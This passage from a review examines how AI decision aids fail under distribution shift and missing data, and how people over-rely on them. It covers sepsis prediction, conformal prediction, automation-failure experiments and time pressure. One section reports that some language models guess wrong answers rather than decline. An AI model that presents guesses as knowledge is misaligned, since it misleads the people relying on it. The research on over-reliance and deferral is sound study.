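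A later comparison, *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (2026), had more mixed results. It gave four emergency doctors in China and a set of AI models the same 307 chest-pain cases, with information released in stages. The doctors missed a dangerous diagnosis in 33.6% of cases, less often than four of the models did. Individual doctors' rates ranged from 25.6% to 50.0%, a wider spread than among the models, so their average is a weak guide to doctors in general. The doctors' costs were also the highest, because they ordered more examinations before deciding. That is a sensible response to uncertainty, but doctors can't do this when the laboratory is cut off. The models' reasoning failures commonly involved letting a single test value decide the diagnosis. A model that does this would be very vulnerable to error if that value were wrong.

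### Unfamiliar cases

A model can make mistakes on complete and accurate data if they differ from the data it was trained on, a problem called distribution shift. Disaster mapping almost always has this problem, because every disaster is new. *Advancing All-Weather Building Damage Mapping to the Instance Level* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest in which teams used satellite images to find each building in a disaster area and label it intact, damaged or destroyed. The software compared an ordinary photograph from before the disaster with a radar image from afterwards, since radar works at night and through cloud.

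In the first phase of the contest, teams were scored on new images from the 14 disasters in the training data. The best score was 0.513, where 1 would be perfect. The final phase used images of a California wildfire and a hurricane in Jamaica, neither of which was in the training data. Every team in both phases did worse in the final, and the winner of the first phase fell to 0.069. The best final score, 0.182, came from another team. An agency that had chosen its software by the first-phase scores would have bought a system that did less than half as well on the new disasters as the best one available. The contest did not measure how well human analysts would do with the same images.

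Adding a second kind of sensor can reduce the drop in performance on unfamiliar disasters. *The Potential of Copernicus Satellites for Disaster Response* (2025) compared damage mapping from optical images alone with mapping from optical and radar images together. Adding radar raised the score from 0.677 to 0.710 on new disasters but only from 0.756 to 0.761 on familiar ones, so a test on familiar disasters alone would have understated its benefit on new ones.

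Developers can also hide some inputs during training so that the model learns to work without them. A model can train on a thousand different combinations of missing instruments in an afternoon, far more than a person could rehearse. Hiding inputs at random prepares the model for random failures, but a flood is more likely to disable the gauges in the deepest water. Developers would have to hide those gauges during training to prepare the model for a flood.

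### The Epic sepsis model

In medicine, moving a model from one hospital to another can be enough to make cases unfamiliar. Epic Systems, which makes record-keeping software for hospitals, released a model for predicting sepsis in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Several external validations, including one in 2021, found it poor at distinguishing patients who developed sepsis from those who didn't. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that such results range from 0.47 to 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The model used the same fixed formula at every hospital. Its inputs also included antibiotics, so its predictions could reflect doctors' existing suspicions.

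In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital system can adjust using data from its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 visits at four American health systems. The new version scored between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same visits. It did nearly as well when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis, so its performance doesn't just reflect their suspicions. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the old version.

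Epic found the new version's scores unreliable in the first hour for patients without a blood count, and recommended suppressing them. Wong and colleagues therefore left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within that hour and had no blood count, so their headline results cover only cases where the model had enough data. The excluded patients made up between 9.8% and 30.1% of all sepsis cases, depending on the site. At the Michigan site, an alert threshold that caught 60% of the remaining cases would have caught only 42% of all cases. Suppressing an unreliable score is still better than showing it, and some of these patients may have been so obviously ill that nobody needed a warning.

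The alert threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases also differed between hospitals. It was a score of 14 out of 100 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a patient with a score of 20 would have triggered an alert in Michigan but not at Emory. At these settings, only 13% to 26% of the patients flagged had sepsis.

### Why confidence can stay high

The usual measure of a model's calibration, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into groups by stated confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its actual accuracy:

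ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here N is the number of predictions, n_b is the number in group b, acc_b is the share of that group that was correct, and conf_b is the group's average stated confidence.

A hypothetical model makes 1,000 predictions, 600 with 95% confidence and 400 with 70%. In normal conditions, 570 of the first group and 280 of the second are right, so the calibration error is zero and the accuracy is 85%. When the cases change, the model assigns the same confidence as before, but only 75% of the first group and 55% of the second are right. The calibration error is now 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.15, or 0.18. Accuracy has fallen to 67%, while average confidence is still 85%. Nobody can calculate the new error without the correct answers, which in an emergency may arrive days later or never.

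A typical model's confidence doesn't drop when its data are wrong or unfamiliar, because it calculates confidence from the same learned pattern as the answer. Suppose a model has learned that every extra ten heartbeats a minute doubles the odds of sepsis, and that a patient at 80 beats has a 1% chance. If a faulty sensor then reports 300, the model doubles the odds 22 times and gives a probability above 99.99%. A nurse would see at once that the reading was absurd, but the formula doesn't include the point where the pattern stops applying. A range check would catch this error, but it would miss a false reading of 130 from the same sensor, because 130 is a plausible heart rate.

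### When to leave a case undecided

Deferral requires software to detect the cases it is likely to get wrong. Language models can do a simple version of this by declining to answer, and they differ greatly in how often they do. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, introduced a test of factual knowledge that includes a guessing rate. This is the share of the questions a model failed to answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer instead of a partial one or none. In October 2026, the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* reported guessing rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In November, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

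A model that often guesses when it doesn't know the answer can still get a high score. Based on the figures in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly and about 12% wrongly, while Gemini 4 Carbon answers 58% correctly and about 5% wrongly. The better choice depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The test measures recall of facts under normal conditions, so it doesn't show how often these models would guess if a sensor failed or half of a patient's file were missing.

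For models that output a probability, the simplest method is a confidence threshold. If a mistake is ten times as bad as referring a case to a person, the system should act only when it is more than 90% confident. The hypothetical model above would then act on its 600 confident predictions and refer the other 400. It would make 30 mistakes in normal conditions and 150 after the change in cases. It would refer 400 cases either way, so a supervisor watching the number of referrals would not notice the increase in mistakes.

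Learned deferral replaces the fixed threshold with a second model. Developers train this model on past cases, including the answers the AI and the person gave, to predict which of them is more likely to be right. It can send a case to a person even when the AI is confident, if the AI has made confident mistakes on similar cases. But if nobody recorded how well the staff did without laboratory results, the second model can only extrapolate to those cases.

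Conformal prediction gives a set of answers instead of one, with a mathematical guarantee that the set contains the right answer in a chosen share of cases, called the coverage. To get 90% coverage for a model that diagnoses chest pain, a hospital could take 1,000 past patients whose diagnoses are known and who were not used in training. For each patient, it subtracts the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis from 1. It then ranks the results from smallest to largest and takes the 901st. If that number is 0.85, the set for each new patient includes every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 15%. For example, if the model gives a heart attack 55%, a lung clot 30% and every other diagnosis 10% or less, the set contains the heart attack and the clot.

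The guarantee holds even if the model is poor. If the new patient comes from the same population as the 1,000, their surprise is equally likely to rank anywhere among the combined 1,001. The chance that it falls in the first 901 is 901/1,001, just over 90%. A poor model keeps this coverage by producing large sets. The sets also provide a natural rule for deferral. The system acts when the set contains one answer and calls a person when it contains several.

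### How the guarantee fails

The 90% is an average, and *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) warns that it does not guarantee the same coverage for every subgroup. Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 patients had blood results and 200 didn't. The sets contain the right diagnosis for 95% of patients with results and 70% of those without. Among 1,000 new patients with the same mix, the sets will be right for 760 + 140, or 900. Then the laboratory link becomes unreliable, and 800 of the next 1,000 patients have no results. If coverage within each group stays the same, the sets will be right for 190 + 560, or 750. Coverage has dropped from 90% to 75%, although the model and the threshold are unchanged.

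The assumption that new patients come from the same population as the old ones no longer held. A change in the mix of diagnoses can also violate this assumption, as *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) showed by resampling a set of test images so that some diagnoses became more common. Coverage can't fall by more than the size of the shift. In the hospital example, the share of patients without results rose by 60 percentage points, so coverage could in theory have dropped to 30%. *C-GRPO* (2026) tested a bound of this type on a language model calibrated on school mathematics problems, and coverage stayed well above the bound even on very different questions.

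Real shifts can still be severe. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, built models for eight supply-chain tasks using records from before February 2020. Lee used data from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic to calibrate the models for 90% coverage, then tested them on data from after July 2020. Coverage fell by 0.1 percentage points on one task and by 77.1 on another. On the tasks where coverage fell most, the models became more confident as they went wrong, so a rule that defers only when the model is unsure would have helped least on these tasks, even though they most needed it.

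Standard tests for changes in the data flagged all eight tasks and were almost no help in predicting which models would fail. A model's reliance on its most important input was a better predictor. In the three models that lost more than 70 points, one input accounted for between 47% and 54% of the predictions. In another model the top input accounted for 43%, but performance barely fell, apparently because the second most important input stayed stable. The pattern held for only one family of models, but hospitals and grid operators could check for this reliance before a breakdown, without waiting for new data.

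Fresh calibration cases can restore the coverage guarantee. In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) recovered some of the lost coverage without knowing the correct answers to the new cases, but the prediction sets grew larger, which leaves more cases for people to decide.

The hospital in the example could prepare a separate threshold for patients without blood results. Basing it on the 200 past patients who had none would be a mistake if doctors had skipped the tests because those patients seemed well, since an outage would also remove sick patients' results. It would be safer to delete the blood results from the 800 complete records, run the model again and set the threshold from its new errors, because an outage would remove the results of patients like these. The same method works for any data loss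 the hospital anticipates.

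## How people respond when automation fails

Deferral and larger prediction sets pass more cases to people as data get worse. Whether this helps depends on how well people take over, often after long periods of only monitoring the system. The earlier worked example assumed people could cut their reliance on the AI from 80% to 20% when conditions degraded, but experiments on automation failure suggest that many people change their behaviour late or too little.

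### From failure to repair

When automation fails, someone has to notice the failure, diagnose it, take over the task and act correctly. Psychologists in Berlin use a simulation in which these steps depend on each other, described in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012). The participant supervises the life-support system of a space capsule, which runs by itself until a fault occurs, such as a leaking valve or a broken sensor. An alarm then lights up and a clock starts counting. The participant can usually find the cause by opening two to four readings, each of which stays on the screen for ten seconds. They then order a repair, which takes a minute, and control the affected part of the system by hand in the meantime. A wrong diagnosis prolongs this manual work, because the alarm stays red and the participant has to keep the system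 going until they find the right repair.

A high degree of automation can slow every step of people's response when it fails. People who don't need the details of a process to do their job tend to stop following them, so they notice problems later. In *Effects of Levels of Automation on Air Traffic Controller Situation Awareness*, participants working with unreliable automation took longer to detect upcoming collisions when it handled later stages of the task than when it only gathered information. Participants with less situation awareness, meaning current knowledge of details such as the aircraft's altitudes and destinations, did worse.

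Diagnosis gets harder because the fault could lie in the process, in the automation or in both. To take over, the person has to find out what the automation has already done and stop it from counteracting their actions. Finally, acting requires the manual skills that Bainbridge warned would fade.

Manzey and colleagues gave 56 engineering students either no help with the capsule's faults or one of three aids. The first aid only diagnosed the fault. The second also listed the necessary actions, and the third, the most automated, carried them out once the student had confirmed the plan. The aids improved performance and reduced workload while they were working. When the aids failed, only students with the most automated one had trouble returning to manual control. Staying involved in the repairs preserved the other students' ability to carry them out, but did not make them more careful about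 the diagnosis, which students accepted without enough checking whichever aid they had.

### The lumberjack effect

In a 2014 meta-analysis, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments on the degree of automation. To be included, an experiment had to compare different degrees of automation and measure performance on the automated task, as well as either performance after an unexpected failure or situation awareness before it (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020, *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*). Higher degrees of automation went with better routine performance and lower workload, but also with worse performance after a failure and poorer situation awareness. These drawbacks appeared mainly once the automation went beyond informing people and began choosing actions for them.

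Wickens and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because "the higher the trees are, the harder they fall". A likely reason for the boundary between informing and choosing is that a person who receives only a diagnosis must know the current state of the system to work out what to do, whereas someone who receives a finished plan can approve it without looking at anything else.

An older experiment with pilots fits this pattern. Manzey and colleagues recount how Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested two aids for handling aircraft icing. One told pilots whether the ice was on the wing or the tailplane, and the other also recommended a response. Pilots made better decisions with either aid when it was right, but when it was wrong they did worse than with no aid, and worse still with the aid that recommended a response. They followed wrong advice even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted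 it.

One exception is a 2002 study by Lorenz and colleagues, in which the most automated aid carried out its plan unless the participant vetoed it within a fixed time. After a complete failure, participants who had used this aid did better than those whose aid only made recommendations, apparently because they had spent more time checking its diagnoses. Manzey and colleagues warn that differences in time pressure and strong practice effects make this result hard to interpret. Still, it suggests that people can still check a highly automated aid if they have the time and a reason to.

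### Does it hold in a real control room?

Few of the 18 experiments involved professionals in realistic workplaces. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning consider this a serious weakness. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), a set of their slides, lists simulator studies going back to 1997. In a response to another researcher, they say they build knowledge from prototypes and experiments in complex workplaces. They have little faith in general models "of questionable predictive value".

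Jamieson and Skraaning tested the lumberjack effect in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), using expert operators in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. The operators tested the plant's pressure-relief system either without help or with a computerised procedure system at one of three degrees of automation. During the scenario, a valve failed to close. Operators with a higher degree of automation handled the failure no worse, and their measured situation awareness was better. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

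Wickens and colleagues replied that only the valve had failed, while the procedure software kept working. Software that helps people manage faults should help them more when it does more. A test of the lumberjack effect would have required the software itself to fail or suggest a wrong step. They also objected to the measure of awareness, which asked operators how important various readings were, because an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open or closed.

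The study also did not measure routine performance, so it could not show whether operators had gained anything in normal operation that they might lose in a failure. It had only eight crews in each condition, perhaps too few to reveal a difference. When asked directly, the operators reported the kind of problems that the lumberjack model predicts.

The objection about the valve is convincing, so the nuclear study does not refute the lumberjack effect. The study is still useful to people who run plants, since they also need to know whether working automation makes it harder to deal with a broken valve. But Wickens and colleagues had no comparable experiment in which the software failed while expert crews were using it, and they accept that the question remains open for real workplaces. The meta-analysis is good evidence about what happens in laboratories, but plant designers can't use it to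 predict how large the effect would be in a control room.

### When the highlighting fails

An air traffic experiment from 2025 shows that automation failures may cause problems even when the system only directs people's attention and leaves the choice of action to them.

The 192 participants had to deal with conflicts, meaning aircraft on course to come too close to each other, in a simulated sector of airspace. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, a study from the same laboratory, describes such a simulation. One screen shows a map of aircraft moving along their flight paths. A second lists each aircraft's altitude and route, and logs every action by the participant or the automation.

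The experiment used two aids. The less automated one highlighted conflicts and near misses on the display and left participants to resolve the conflicts. The more automated one resolved conflicts for them. Some participants had one aid and some had both, and the automation failed once. The table compares the share of participants who missed this failure with the share among those who had only the more automated aid.

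| Aids the participant had | What failed | Share who missed it, compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Resolving only | Resolving | – |
| Highlighting and resolving | Resolving | 0.08 lower |
| Highlighting and resolving | Both | 0.15 higher |
| Highlighting only | Highlighting | 0.42 higher |

When the resolving system failed but the highlighting still worked, participants noticed the failure 23.6 seconds sooner than those who had the resolving system alone. A highlighted conflict that nobody was resolving was in effect a sign of the failure. When the highlighting failed, many more people missed the conflict. If the four groups were the same size, each had 48 people, so the differences in the table amount to about 4, 7 and 20 people. The first difference could easily be smaller or larger if the experiment were repeated, but the last is too large to be explained by a few inattentive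 participants.

People with highlighting alone had resolved every conflict by hand, so they had more practice at acting than anyone with the resolving system. But they had stopped searching for conflicts because the highlighting did that for them. Participants with the resolving system alone had no highlights to wait for, and more of them found the conflict. Software that only informs can take over all of the noticing, and when it fails silently, the person has no reason to start the other three steps. The Boston alert for amiodarone patients failed in this way when it stopped firing.

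The group with the lower degree of automation did far worse after a failure than the group with the higher degree, which is the reverse of the lumberjack effect and complicates the rule that less automation is safer. A low degree of automation protects people's ability to do the steps they still perform, but not the steps they have handed over, such as noticing a problem, which has to happen before any of the others.

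It is less clear why people who lost both aids did better than those who lost only highlighting. Perhaps people who had to act on every highlight came to treat the highlights as their task list, while those with both aids had less to do and more time to look around.

The results also allow a rough estimate of when highlighting is worth adding to a resolving system. Let *q* be the share of the resolving system's failures in which the highlighting also fails. Adding highlighting changes the share of missed failures by −0.08(1 − *q*) + 0.15*q*, which is an improvement if *q* is below 0.08/0.23, or about 35%. The estimate rests on small groups and does not count the 23.6 seconds as a benefit, but it shows why designers should check what the two aids have in common. If both use the same radar data and the same predictions of aircraft positions, many faults will disable both at once, and *q* could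 be well above 35%. A highlighting system with its own data would fail at the same time as the resolving system less often.

### Failures that people know about

When a system announces that it has failed, people should not have to notice the failure themselves. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, studied how drivers cope when there is no announcement, for example when a car loses track of the edge of its lane and starts to follow another marking.

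Mole and colleagues simulated silent failures of automated steering on a bend. Drivers had to keep the car on the road, and took control by pulling a paddle behind the steering wheel. The researchers measured how much time was left, once the driver reacted, before the car would leave its lane. In one version of the failure, the car would leave its lane after 4.7 seconds, so a driver who reacted after 1.5 seconds would have had 3.2 seconds left to correct the steering.

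Drivers reacted more slowly and less consistently when the failure was milder. Average reaction times can hide the danger of this variation. If a failure allows 4.7 seconds to react, and one driver takes one second and another takes five, their average of three seconds looks safe, but the second driver has already left the lane. A model by Mole and colleagues that includes this variation predicted high rates of unsafe outcomes in plausible failures. The real rates may be even higher, because the car drifted to some extent in every trial, so the drivers knew what to look for. Distraction also affected their responses.

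A warning would have spared these drivers the search for the failure, but they would still have had to diagnose it, take over and steer. Those steps can also go wrong, as they did on Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. According to *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems*, the automatic flight system handed control to the crew shortly after it detected faulty readings from an airspeed sensor. The pilots then had to fly with instruments that disagreed, and the aircraft stalled. The accident report listed the lack of any training in flying by hand at high altitude as a contributing cause.

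#### A chess experiment

People can also learn about a failure from its results. *Experimental data on trial-by-trial AI assistance, feedback, human confidence and decisions* (Chong, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which 100 people each solved 30 chess puzzles. For each puzzle they chose a move on their own, saw the AI's suggestion, made a final move and received feedback on it. In one group, the AI was right 80% of the time for the first 20 puzzles and 20% of the time for the last ten. The other group had the bad AI first, then the good one. The published description mentions no announcement of the change, but the feedback gave participants a good chance of discovering it.

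Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed these data as a stress test. Among people whose AI got worse, the share of good final moves was 0.696 on puzzles 11 to 20, fell to 0.208 on the next five and recovered only to 0.328 on the last five. Harder puzzles don't explain the drop, because the moves people chose before seeing the AI's suggestion showed no comparable change relative to the other group. Of the 48 people whose earlier scores were high enough for a meaningful comparison, only four returned to at least 90% of their previous level.

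The drop from 0.696 to 0.208 looks like severe over-reliance, since 0.208 is roughly what people would have scored by copying every suggestion from an AI that was right 20% of the time, but part of it may be the loss of good help. Suppose a weak player can find a good move in a quarter of the puzzles alone, and might reach 70% with an AI that is right 80% of the time. If the AI gets worse and the player starts ignoring it at once, their score will still fall to 25%. The recovery from 0.208 to 0.328 is better evidence that people had been following bad suggestions, because they improved while the AI stayed just as poor.

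*Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves* (Chong et al., 2022) reports that people's confidence in themselves, not their confidence in the AI, determined whether they accepted its suggestions. People often blamed themselves for bad results that were the AI's fault. They then became less sure of their own choices and relied even more on the poorly performing AI. When feedback shows only that a result was bad, people have to work out who was responsible, and they may wrongly blame themselves. An announcement that the AI had become less accurate would at least have correctly identified the source of the errors.

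### Following wrong advice

A cleaner way to measure over-reliance is to ask people to answer the same case before and after they see wrong advice. Liu measured it this way using data from three other experiments.

| Task | Participants | Right before wrong advice | Right after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging art | 244 | 51.2% | 34.0% |
| Dermatology | 223 | 51.0% | 43.9% |
| Planning trips | 258 | 47.3% | 45.7% |

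The loss from wrong advice ranges from 17 percentage points to less than two, so wrong advice does not always cause much harm. In trip planning, people did poorly when the AI was wrong, but they had done nearly as poorly on the same cases before seeing its advice. An evaluator without those initial answers would have blamed the AI for most of the mistakes.

The participants in the dermatology study had an average of 15.5 years' experience, and bad advice hurt them less than it hurt the people judging art. They may have been better at spotting bad advice, but part of their resistance was to advice in general. When the AI was right and their first answer was wrong, they corrected it only about 10% of the time, compared with 31% for the art participants. Within the art study, too, the people who were least affected by wrong advice tended to do worse on the cases where the AI was right.

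#### The nursing experiment

Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports much larger losses in an experiment by Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods. They asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to assess ten patients remotely. Participants saw each patient's vital signs and laboratory results, and rated from 0 to 10 how concerned they were that the patient would soon need emergency care. They did this with no AI help, an AI prediction of the percentage risk, AI notes pointing out the relevant data, or both the prediction and the notes.

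*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the researchers' account of their own study, reports that people were 53% to 67% better at telling emergencies from other cases with the AI's most accurate predictions than without AI. With its most misleading predictions, they were 96% to 120% worse.

A loss can exceed 100% because the measure is the difference between people's concern about emergency patients and their concern about other patients. Suppose, for illustration, that nurses without AI give emergency patients an average rating of 7 and other patients a 3, a gap of four points. A 60% improvement would widen the gap to 6.4 points. A 100% loss would close it, so nobody could use the ratings to tell which patients were in danger. A 120% loss would make the gap −0.8, meaning that nurses would on average worry more about the patients who were safe.

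The AI's worst mistakes included cases that participants found easy without it. A hybrid system should do well in such cases, because the person knows enough to correct the AI. But participants did not reliably recognise when the predictions were right or wrong. The notes hardly helped, even when the data they pointed to contradicted the prediction. Rayo thought the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, had "roundly overwhelmed" them.

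These figures show that having a person in the loop can provide almost no protection in the cases where it is most needed. Seeing the AI's answer seems to have changed many people's judgement before they could decide whether to rely on it, as may also have happened in the experiment by Shi and colleagues. Because the figures describe the AI at its best and worst on ten cases, they can't show whether it would help or harm patients on average, which depends on how often it is badly wrong.

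#### Why people don't catch the error

One reason people follow a faulty aid is that they don't check its advice. Manzey and colleagues summarise earlier experiments with the space capsule in which between 21% and 75% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis from their aid. Most who accepted it had not checked the readings that would have revealed the mistake. People who had never seen the aid fail, for example in training, were the least likely to check. Only a minority of those who checked everything necessary still followed the aid.

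The minority who follow wrong advice even after opening the right readings are harder to help. In a second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, some people noticed that the readings contradicted the aid and decided to believe the aid anyway. Others opened the readings without taking in what they showed, which the researchers compare to looking without seeing. A rule that forces operators to open every reading would help people who don't look, but not these two groups.

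In the same experiment, a failure changed people's behaviour more than a long run of correct advice did. One bad experience can therefore make people more careful, but people who use an AI that rarely fails have few of them. Harvard D3, a university institute for research on digital technology and business, describes a similar effect in an experiment by Dell'Acqua. Recruiters with a visibly imperfect AI spent more time on each application and checked the AI's claims, while recruiters with a better AI worked faster and left more to it. Dell'Acqua does not recommend using worse AI, but an organisation that upgrades its AI should expect its staff to check less.

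Kahn and colleagues trace over-reliance to technical design and organisations as well as to users. A result that Liu reanalysed supports looking beyond users. In a logical-reasoning task, a tutorial helped people who had misjudged their own performance judge it about a third more accurately, but their final answers after misleading advice did not measurably improve. People can know how well they perform overall without knowing which of the AI's answers are wrong.

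### From students to professionals

Many of the participants in these experiments were students, who are cheap to recruit and have time to take part, whereas a power plant can spare few of its operators. Whether the students' results apply to professionals depends on the step being studied.

Professionals are clearly better than students at diagnosing problems and acting on them. An air traffic controller knows which routes tend to produce conflicts, and an experienced plant operator can often recognise a fault from a few readings. A student who learned a simulation that morning lacks this experience. Students' reaction times and error rates are therefore poor estimates for trained staff, and the figure of 23.6 seconds is unsuitable for planning a real control room.

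Expertise protects people less against trusting a system too much. The pilots in the icing experiment followed wrong advice. Some experienced participants in the dermatology study did too, though less often than the people judging art. The 12 licensed nurses at Ohio State were too few to show whether qualified nurses would cope better than students. AI Frontiers, drawing on several such experiments, reports that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicted who would recover from an AI's mistakes.

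Fewer studies have tested professionals directly. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe tested expert operators with three realistic levels of automation and confirmed some of the results from simple tasks with untrained participants. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run three large experiments on common control-room tasks. Its programme includes both novices and formerly licensed operators, so researchers can check where students are an adequate substitute.

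Students may even be readier than professionals for a failure. They have usually finished their training only an hour or two before the automation fails, and they know that something is likely to happen in an experiment. A professional may have gone years without a failure and last practised the manual task months ago. Researchers can bring experienced operators into a simulator, but the operators will then be more alert than they are at work. The 2025 air traffic experiment limited this problem by having the automation fail only once, because after the first failure every participant expects another.

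## Decisions under time pressure, heavy workload and fatigue

Automation can fail when its operators are already rushed, overloaded or tired. Some people under strain accept a system's advice without checking it, while others ignore it.

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) explain in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* that stress narrows attention, so people use less of the available information and hold less of it in mind. People also tend to start from the first answer they come across, called an anchor, and move away from it as they think. Under time pressure they stop sooner and end up closer to the anchor. The same habit can therefore make people rely more on the AI's recommendation if they see it first, or stick to their own answer if they have already chosen one.

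*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes two studies in which having more time had different effects on how people used AI advice. Rastogi and colleagues showed people an AI's prediction at the start of a task, and those with more time moved further away from wrong predictions. Cao and colleagues showed the AI's recommendation only after people had answered, and those with more time were more likely to accept it.

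Time pressure can also reduce checking. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, cite a study in which people with an automated aid searched medical X-rays less when they had to hurry. Researchers disagree about how generally time pressure increases reliance on automation. *Offloading Score* (2026) treats the effect as well established, and so holds that a valid measure of reliance should give programmers higher scores when they have one hour for a task than when they have four. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, call the evidence mixed and cite an experiment in which people relied on automation less when time was short.

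### Workload and fatigue in simulated air traffic control

Natalie Griffiths and colleagues at the University of Western Australia tracked operators' strain in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*. They asked 204 students to supervise simulated air traffic for three half-hour sessions. For half of the students, the automation resolved conflicts between aircraft by moving one aircraft to a new altitude. For the other half, it only highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the students decided which ones to separate. The automation failed to deal with six of the 30 conflicts. Every three minutes, the simulation paused for students to rate their workload, fatigue, engagement and trust in the automation from 1 to 10.

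When the automation missed a conflict, students with the higher degree of automation took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve it, in line with the lumberjack effect. The two groups did not reliably differ in how many of the missed conflicts they resolved.

The researchers then compared each student's last two ratings before a failure with that student's own average. In a logistic regression, the student's odds of resolving the missed conflict were 1.75 times lower for each point of workload above that average, and 1.40 times lower for each point of fatigue. For example, a student who normally resolves 80% of missed conflicts has odds of 4 to 1. With one extra point of workload, the odds would be about 2.3 to 1, or 70%. With one extra point of fatigue, they would be about 2.9 to 1, or 74%.

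Comparing each student with themselves rules out the explanation that weaker students feel more overloaded. But the researchers did not control the strain, so a busy stretch of traffic might have both raised the workload ratings and made conflicts harder to spot.

Students were 1.36 times more likely to resolve a missed conflict when their trust was one point above their own average. This is surprising if trust leads to over-reliance. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that trust may have risen as students got better at predicting what the automation would do.

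Workload seemed to matter more for students with highlighting (2.02 times per point) than for the others (1.51). However, allowing for such differences did not improve the statistical model, so the study gives little reason to think that either degree of automation protects an overloaded operator better.

In the group's 2022 study of the more automated system, students took over more slowly when their trust rose, and those who were less tired than others took over faster when their fatigue rose. Workload had no effect. None of these results held in 2025. The later students reported more workload and fatigue, which may explain part of the difference. The figures of 1.75 and 1.40 therefore need to be replicated before anyone uses them to decide when an operator should take a break. They also describe students after a few hours at a computer, and fatigue on a night shift may be worse.

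### Advice against the clock

Swaroop and colleagues asked 316 people to solve puzzles in which they prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by following written rules. The best medicine scored 1, an acceptable but inferior one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time and an inferior one 20% of the time, for an average score of 0.70. Some participants worked with a timer and a recommended time of 60 seconds per puzzle.

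Without AI, the timer cut the average time per puzzle from 86 to 44 seconds and the score from 0.66 to 0.51. When people saw the AI's recommendation at the start, the timer cut their time from 76 to 41 seconds but their score only from 0.77 to 0.74. The timer also increased over-reliance on the AI. When the AI did not recommend the best medicine, people copied it 59% of the time with the timer and 41% without. This had little effect on the average score because the AI was usually right.

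Other participants had to answer before they saw the recommendation. With the timer, they took 55 seconds per puzzle and scored 0.76, and their final answer matched the AI's in 44% of the cases where the AI's answer was not the best. Answering first took 14 seconds longer and cut over-reliance by 15 percentage points. The extra time is worthwhile when the AI may be failing and 14 seconds are available.

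People may also keep rushing after time pressure ends. In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched a timer on and off every five minutes. Those who had worked with the timer on kept working quickly once it was off.

#### Matching faces

Hua and colleagues showed 129 people pairs of photographs for two, five or ten seconds and asked whether each pair showed the same person. Participants answered, saw a simulated face recognition system's answer and answered again. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time.

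The paper's averages imply that people alone were right 67.6% of the time after viewing for ten seconds and 62.8% after two. With the system's help, they were right 79.8% and 77.6% of the time, so the system helped more when time was short. But at each viewing time, its help closed about half of the gap between people's accuracy and the system's, as if people followed it in half of all cases. They changed their answers more often after two seconds, perhaps mainly because they had more mistakes to correct.

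It is unclear whether time pressure made people accept more of the system's mistakes. Seeing a wrong answer from the system reduced the share of correct responses by 44% when people had two seconds to look and by 31% when they had ten. But the system made only two mistakes at each viewing time, so this difference could be due to chance.

#### Experts under a time limit

In a study by Rosbach and colleagues, 28 pathology professionals, most with over 15 years' experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. They had ten seconds per image for half of the images. The time limit raised their average error from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points without AI, and from 11.7 to 12.2 with it.

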